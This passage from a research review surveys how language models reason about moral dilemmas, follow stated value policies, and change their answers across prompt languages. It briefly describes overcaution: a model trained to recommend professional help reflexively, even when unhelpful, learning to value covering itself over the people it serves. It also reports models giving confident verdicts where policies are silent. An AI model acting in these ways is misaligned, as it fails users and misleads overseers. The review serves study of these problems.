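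Only Rajesh's story sets a community's values against an individual's, and the models' baseline stances on it differ. ChatGPT mostly answered that Rajesh should refuse the room, which is the answer the key assigns to community-first policies. GPT-3 favored "yes" in all four stories, which the authors suspect reflects a habit of saying yes. GPT-4 is therefore the only good example of the preference they describe among the three models whose baseline stances they report.

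A much larger test found a preference in the other direction. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas, and the more consistent models chose community over the individual in 72% of cases. The two results can both be true, because "community" in this test means the group's needs, not religious tradition. Luther and Brown's survey still makes a Western tilt plausible, but four dilemmas are far too few to establish it.

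### Did alignment make ChatGPT rigid?

The team suggests that "aggressive alignment" may have made ChatGPT keep to its own stance, since it had more training on human feedback than text-davinci-003 and scored 15 points lower. Their other results don't fit this explanation. GPT-4 was also trained on human feedback and did best. Text-davinci-003 beat text-davinci-002, which had no training on human feedback. GPT-3, which had no alignment, was the most rigid of the five models. ChatGPT also cost a tenth as much to run as text-davinci-003, so the two probably differed in more than their alignment.

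*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) later gave the general worry some support. It reports that current post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, can make a model harder to steer through its prompt. It also offers a training method that reduces the problem, so rigidity seems to depend on how developers train a model rather than on whether they align it.

### Fixed limits and adjustable defaults

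The large developers have since settled on a mixture of fixed rules and adjustable defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that nobody can override, mostly against catastrophic or physical harm and illegal acts, and a larger set of defaults that developers and users can change. A user who asks for a "roast" should get one, despite a default against abuse, but no instruction should get a user help building a bomb. The customer-service example is easy to handle under this approach, because ending rude conversations would be a default that the developer could change.

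OpenAI gives some of the same reasons as Rao's team. The company doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey according to their own view of what is good for society, because they would then be judging morality "at a very broad level". It also argues that greater intelligence won't settle how a model should trade one value against another. That is a reason to doubt that a neutral model could reason its way to the right answer without being given values.

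Anthropic instills more through training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want the company's models to have good values and the judgment to apply them, with only a few absolute prohibitions. Businesses can adjust the models' default behavior within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the business's limits. For example, an airline can tell the model not to discuss the weather, and the model should assume there is a sensible reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays.

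There is a good case for training values into a model. Rules and policies fail in situations that their writers did not foresee, and a model with sound values has something to fall back on. It can also refuse harmful instructions from a business, whereas a neutral model would follow a cruel policy as faithfully as a kind one. Askell and colleagues add that training on even narrow rules can change a model's character. A model trained to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person, may learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to.

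Askell and colleagues admit that judgment is less predictable than rules and harder to check. Their approach also leaves a private company to decide what good values are, so the worry Rao's team has about whose values get into the training data fully applies to it. But Rao's team mostly criticizes fixed rankings and rigid rules, and Askell and colleagues expressly reject "a fixed set of 'correct' values". The two groups still disagree about how much moral judgment a model should have before anyone gives it a policy.

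### Do current models follow stated values?

Models mostly follow the values given in the prompt, and do so better when the prompt states them outright. Yuan and colleagues measured how often a model reversed its original choice when the prompt ranked the other value higher, which is roughly the opposite of bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 83% of cases and GPT-4o in 71%. When the prompt only gave examples of choices that reflected the preferred value, no model did so in more than 44% of cases.

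Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, told GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by a single supreme value. They tried ten values with each model, and the requested value ranked first all 20 times, even when it was power or pleasure, which the models otherwise ranked near the bottom. This is easier than following a ranking, though, because one value takes priority over all the others.

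Ranking the values seems to help. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), a system prompt listed a person's strongest values and told the model to put them above the person's lower-priority ones. Without the part about lower priorities, the correlation between the model's answers and the person's values fell from 0.36 to 0.30. This supports the team's idea of a policy as an ordering, although a correlation of 0.36 is still modest.

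Models are still biased in the sense of the 2023 paper, because their own preferences can interfere with the priorities they are given. *RobotValues*, a test of models that plan actions for household robots, found that stated priorities usually steer the models' choices but sometimes fail to override a default preference. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), which studies both which values a model expresses and how strongly, found that steering works unevenly.

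The most serious weakness appears when a policy does not settle the dilemma, a case the 2023 experiment left out. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gave models 345 high-stakes dilemmas, each with descriptions of characters who hold different values, and asked whether a character would find an action acceptable. When the character ranked one value above the other, GPT-5 was right 95% of the time. When the character valued both equally, so that the right answer was "ambiguous", it was right 24% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the three options. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51% of the time in these cases, and DeepSeek 3.1 was right 12% of the time. If a developer's policy has a gap, many of these models will therefore probably give a definite verdict without warning that the policy did not settle the matter.

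## How the language of the prompt changes a model's moral answers

Tanmay and his co-authors repeated both of their English experiments in other languages, and the models' moral answers changed. GPT-4's P-score, which measures how much weight it gives to principled considerations, fell from 55.68 in English to 42.39 in Hindi. Its accuracy in applying a stated ethical policy fell from 93.3% to 62.7%. Neither study shows why language matters, but later work has made it look less likely that the cause is a model picking up the values of each language's speakers.

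### The foreign-language effect in people

Both studies start from a finding about people. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, asked 317 people about a small train that is about to kill five people. The only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Of those who read the story in their native language, 20% would push him, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign language. Costa's team attributes this foreign-language effect to a foreign language stirring less emotion, so that the horror of pushing someone counts for less against the five lives.

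A second experiment, with 725 people, tested two other explanations. The first was that people answer more randomly in a language they know less well, which would push a low percentage up toward 50%. To test this, the team added a milder story in which pulling a switch diverts the train toward a single victim. In their native language, 81% would pull the switch. Random answers should have lowered that figure in a foreign language, but it was 80%. The second explanation was that some languages, such as Spanish, bring more collectivist norms to mind. But Spanish and English speakers were both more willing to push the man when using their foreign language. Among Spanish speakers, 47% would do so in English and 19% in Spanish, while among English speakers, 40% would do so in Spanish and 18% in English.

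The effect now looks smaller than it did in 2014. Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, reviewed 57 experiments and found the effect fairly consistently among people with an intermediate command of the foreign language, but only for dilemmas that involve direct force. Among highly proficient speakers, it was inconsistent. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, a meta-analysis found that the effect for direct-force dilemmas was below the usual threshold for a small effect.

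The parallel with language models is loose, since a model has no native language in the human sense. Costa's controls for weak language skills and cultural norms are more useful here than the effect itself, because these are also the main suspected causes when a model's answers change.

### The Defining Issues Test in six languages

Khandelwal and colleagues used Google Translate to put the nine stories and their lists of considerations into Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Swahili and Arabic. Native speakers checked all the translations except the Arabic. They confirmed that the meaning was intact and suggested changing one or two words per story for style. The team also checked the translations by translating them back into English. They then used Google Translate to put the models' answers into English and extracted the verdicts and rankings from the English versions.

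The results exclude Arabic because ChatGPT's and Llama2-Chat's answers were cut off at the limit of 4,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The table gives the P-scores for the other languages. The last two columns give GPT-4's average separately for Rest's five published stories and the team's four new ones, calculated from the study's scores for each story.

| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat | GPT-4, old stories | GPT-4, new stories |
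|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.68 | 48.09 | 48.90 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Spanish | 54.12 | 51.18 | 40.72 | 49.8 | 59.5 |
| Russian | 53.27 | 42.27 | 40.62 | 48.2 | 59.6 |
| Chinese | 49.44 | 45.26 | 36.24 | 44.1 | 56.1 |
| Swahili | 47.43 | 39.12 | 30.25 | 42.9 | 53.0 |
| Hindi | 42.39 | 25.63 | – | 35.2 | 51.4 |

ChatGPT scored higher in Spanish than in English. Its published Hindi average is below the random baseline of 30.56, but that figure is too low because it counts the missing score for the Prisoner story as zero. Without that story the average is 28.8, which is still no better than chance.

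The paper's introduction also reports near-random results in Hindi for Llama2-Chat. That must be a mistake, because the methods section excludes Hindi for this model, whose limit of about 4,000 tokens was too short for the Hindi prompts, and the results table has no Hindi row for it. *Machines and morality* (2024), an article from MBZUAI, the university Choudhury joined after Microsoft, notes that Llama2-Chat doesn't support Hindi.

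Almost all of GPT-4's losses outside English are on the published stories. On those it scored 6 to 20 points lower in the other languages than in English, while on the new stories it stayed within 5 points of its English score and exceeded that score in three languages. On the Heinz story alone, it fell from 64.00 in English to 27.03 in Hindi. This pattern is consistent with the earlier suspicion that GPT-4's training text included Rest's test, most likely in English, which would raise its English scores on the published stories but not its other scores.

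Rest's American stories may also translate less well. If so, the other two models' scores should also have dropped more on these stories, and they mostly didn't. But those scores were already close to chance in English, so they had less room to fall.

### The verdicts change separately

The P-score does not measure which verdict a model reaches. GPT-4 scored almost as high in Russian as in English, yet its verdicts differed more between these two languages than between any other pair. The same was true of Llama2-Chat. Across all the models, verdicts in Russian disagreed most with those in other languages, while verdicts in English and Spanish were similar.

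ChatGPT was an exception, giving similar verdicts in Russian and English. It also answered "can't decide" more often than the other models, especially in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. GPT-4's verdicts were the most consistent across languages. Verdicts on some stories hardly varied by language. Every model, in every language, leaned toward hiring the minority applicant in the Webster story and toward sharing clean energy in the Auroria story. All three models' verdicts on whether students should occupy a university building differed by language.

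### Applying an ethical policy in seven languages

In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in which a prompt ranks some values above others. They translated the four stories and the policies with Google Translate, this time keeping Arabic. Each model again received 432 prompts, now in each language.

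The team added a second measure of error, confusion. Among the policies that support a model's baseline stance, it is the share under which the model gives a different answer. In the earlier example, the model's baseline answer is that Monica should refuse to make Aisha first author. Its bias of 33% came from the nine policies that require her to agree. The other nine support refusing, and if the model answers "agree" under two of them, its confusion is 2/9, or 22%.

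Accuracy alone does not distinguish bias from confusion. A model that ignores every policy and repeats its baseline answer has a bias of 100% and no confusion, while one that chooses randomly between the two actions has about 50% of each. Both get half the answers right. In the study, ChatGPT had the highest bias, Llama2-Chat the highest confusion, and GPT-4 the lowest of both.

The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the team's key.

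| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 58.8 | 78.0 |
| Spanish | 88.4 | 49.8 | 62.5 |
| Russian | 87.2 | 60.0 | 70.4 |
| Arabic | 79.4 | 59.5 | 47.3 |
| Swahili | 71.5 | 49.8 | 41.2 |
| Chinese | 69.9 | 53.3 | 60.6 |
| Hindi | 62.7 | 51.8 | 50.7 |
| *Average* | 78.9 | 54.7 | 58.7 |

Several statements in the paper don't fit these numbers. Agarwal and colleagues call Llama2-Chat the weakest ethical reasoner, but it did better than ChatGPT on average and was 19 points ahead in English. They also write that the models did worst in Hindi and Swahili, but GPT-4 did slightly worse in Chinese than in Swahili. This counts against explanations based on the amount of training text, since there is far more of it in Chinese than in Swahili.

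ChatGPT's Spanish and Swahili results match to the decimal at all three levels of policy. This is probably a printing error, so at least one of the two columns is unreliable. GPT-4's English results also match those of the 2023 experiment exactly, which suggests that the team reused them. If so, some of the gap between English and the other languages could come from changes to GPT-4 between the two studies.

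### GPT-4 on Rajesh's room

GPT-4's baseline stance in English was that Rajesh should take the room in the vegetarian neighborhood, but in most of the other languages it was that he should not. The team ran each story 30 times per language without a policy, and GPT-4 gave the same answer every time in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. It gave its majority answer in only 57 to 67% of the runs in Russian, Hindi and Swahili, so its stance in those languages was hardly firm.

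The difference between languages is probably not a cultural effect, even though the story is set in northern India and the English answer is the individualist one. A model that had learned Indian norms from Hindi text should have changed its answer mainly in Hindi, since most places where people speak Spanish, Russian, Chinese or Swahili don't have strict vegetarian neighborhoods.

### What could explain the differences

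Tanmay and his co-authors consider three kinds of explanation, and each leads one to expect something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| The model learned the values of each language's speakers from their texts | Stable differences that match what native speakers think, even in languages the model handles well |
| The model's command of the language is weak | Scores near chance and unstable answers in languages with little training text, with similar failures on tasks unrelated to morality |
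| Translation or cut-off answers introduced errors | Failures on particular sentences, which disappear when native speakers write the text |

Khandelwal and colleagues support the first explanation with the Inglehart–Welzel map of national values. Of the countries they consider, Russia is farthest from the English-speaking ones on this map and Spain is closest, which fits the verdicts. Russia and China are also close together, but the models' verdicts in Russian and Chinese differed considerably. The authors reply that a diagonal line across the map puts Russia on one side and China, Spain and the English-speaking countries on the other. A line chosen after seeing the results is weak evidence, and ChatGPT's similar verdicts in Russian and English don't fit that division.

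Weak language skills are a good explanation for ChatGPT's near-random ranking in Hindi. Khandelwal and colleagues also suggest that for languages such as Hindi and Swahili, a model may translate the question into English, reason in English and translate the answer back. Llama2-Chat did sometimes reply in English to Swahili and Chinese prompts. But a model that worked this way should reach the same verdicts in every language as it does in English, and Agarwal and colleagues report that ChatGPT's baseline answers in English and Hindi conflicted on all four stories.

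GPT-4's results on the most specific policies, called Level 0, suggest a problem with the wording of the text. These policies nearly state the answer, so they should be the easiest to follow, yet in every language except English, GPT-4 did worse on them than on the more general Level 1 policies. In Chinese, it scored 61.8% on Level 0 and 79.9% on Level 1. Clumsy translation could explain this pattern more easily than a lack of moral reasoning.

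The studies can't separate the three explanations because culture, the amount of training text and the quality of machine translation vary together across languages. The team didn't collect native speakers' answers to the stories in either study, so nobody knows how a typical Russian or Swahili speaker would answer. They also didn't test the models in the same languages on an equally hard task without moral content. The bias score doesn't help either, since a model may give its baseline answer because it can't understand a policy in Swahili or because it understands the policy but doesn't follow it.

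### The authors' warning

Agarwal's team, like Khandelwal and colleagues, warns against relying on GPT-4 for real ethical decisions. They call it "perilous" to assume the model is ready to make them, because they tested it in only seven languages. Choudhury told MBZUAI in 2024 that such systems might be more logical than people in some sense, but "more biased to certain values and that is dangerous."

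Agarwal's team also describes ethical reasoning support across cultures and languages as a very promising use of these models. The two views are compatible if the model only advises and a person decides. But a model with GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi would still misapply more than a third of the policies.

### Does the gap remain without translation?

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The current version includes models from 2026, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The team translated two English datasets and one Chinese dataset into the other languages. The fourth dataset, UniMoral, already had dilemmas in all six languages, with judgments collected from speakers of each.

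On UniMoral, introduced in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), the models agreed with the human judgments best in English, with a score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spanish followed with 0.63, Chinese with 0.62, Russian with 0.57, Arabic with 0.47 and Hindi with 0.32. On the Chinese dataset, the models again scored higher in English than in Chinese, though highest in Russian, so translation can't be the main reason for the gap. The scores may not be fully comparable, because each language had its own annotators, and the majority view is harder to predict where annotators disagree more. The paper reports that models were also less confident in Arabic and Hindi, which fits weak language skills.

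The study is evidence against the idea that models absorb local values. Farid and colleagues found that none of the moral values of UniMoral's annotators predicted the models' choices in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. The explanations given by the best model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, were also similar across languages. They appealed mostly to consequences in five of the six languages and mostly to duty in Hindi.

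The gap may depend on what researchers measure. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared the answers of 19 models in more than 100 languages with 40 million human responses. It found no significant disadvantage for languages with little training text, though most of the models matched human preferences poorly overall.

### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

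A model that receives a Chinese prompt usually also reasons in Chinese. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the effects of the two by having nine models judge both English and Chinese stories, reasoning in English and in Chinese for each set. The stories were 847 personal conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas, and the models had to decide whether the narrator was in the wrong.

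Changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of guilty verdicts on the Reddit stories by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.5. The ratio between the two effects was almost the same on the Chinese stories, and it persisted when the team redid the translations with Google Translate. Most models were more lenient in Chinese, but the order of their moral priorities barely changed, so they seem to have applied the same values less strictly.

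The language of the story can still matter for an individual user. When Li and colleagues counted how many single verdicts flipped on the Reddit stories, changing the story's language and changing the reasoning language had about equal effects. The flips caused by the story's language mostly cancelled out in the average, whereas those caused by the reasoning language tended toward leniency. Part of the reasoning-language effect may come from the instruction, which invited the model to play a part by telling it, for example, that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese. Telling it to apply English moral standards reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

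### Do models learn a society's institutions from its language?

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, derived a testable prediction from the cultural explanation. Where officials are corrupt, people may come to see an informal payment for a permit as reasonable. If models learn such attitudes from text, their answers should differ between languages mainly on questions of this kind, and the differences should be largest between the languages of countries whose institutions differ most. He tested six leading models in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali.

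The results only weakly support Tanmay's hypothesis. He found no effect when the questions named the institutional problem outright. When they only hinted at it, answers varied more between languages than they did for private dilemmas about friends or fairness. His main planned test compared the hinted questions with the explicit ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The correlation with the quality of institutions was 0.16, and it became significant only when he excluded Chinese, which he had not planned to do. Answers in Hindi were the most permissive, although Bengali speakers live with more corruption by his measure.

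### The gap in current models

The leading models of 2026 still do better in some languages than in others, though English no longer has a clear lead. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on whether answers to questions about public issues were acceptable, comparing their judgments with labels from native speakers of 14 languages. Even with a detailed checklist in the prompt, each model's scores in its best and worst languages were 11 to 19 points apart.

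| Model | English | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 83.4 (Indonesian) | 70.4 (Urdu) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9 | 85.4 (French) | 74.6 (Urdu) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 86.6 (Thai) | 76.0 (Vietnamese) |

The test uses different questions for each language, so some of the spread probably comes from some languages having harder questions. The task is also closer to content moderation than to resolving a dilemma. The 14 languages don't include Hindi or Swahili, where the 2024 studies found some of the largest losses.

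Another benchmark, from *MET* (2026), adapts high-stakes dilemmas to the culture of each language instead of translating them word for word. This avoids the stiffness of machine translation, but because the story changes along with the language, a difference in answers can't be attributed to the language alone.
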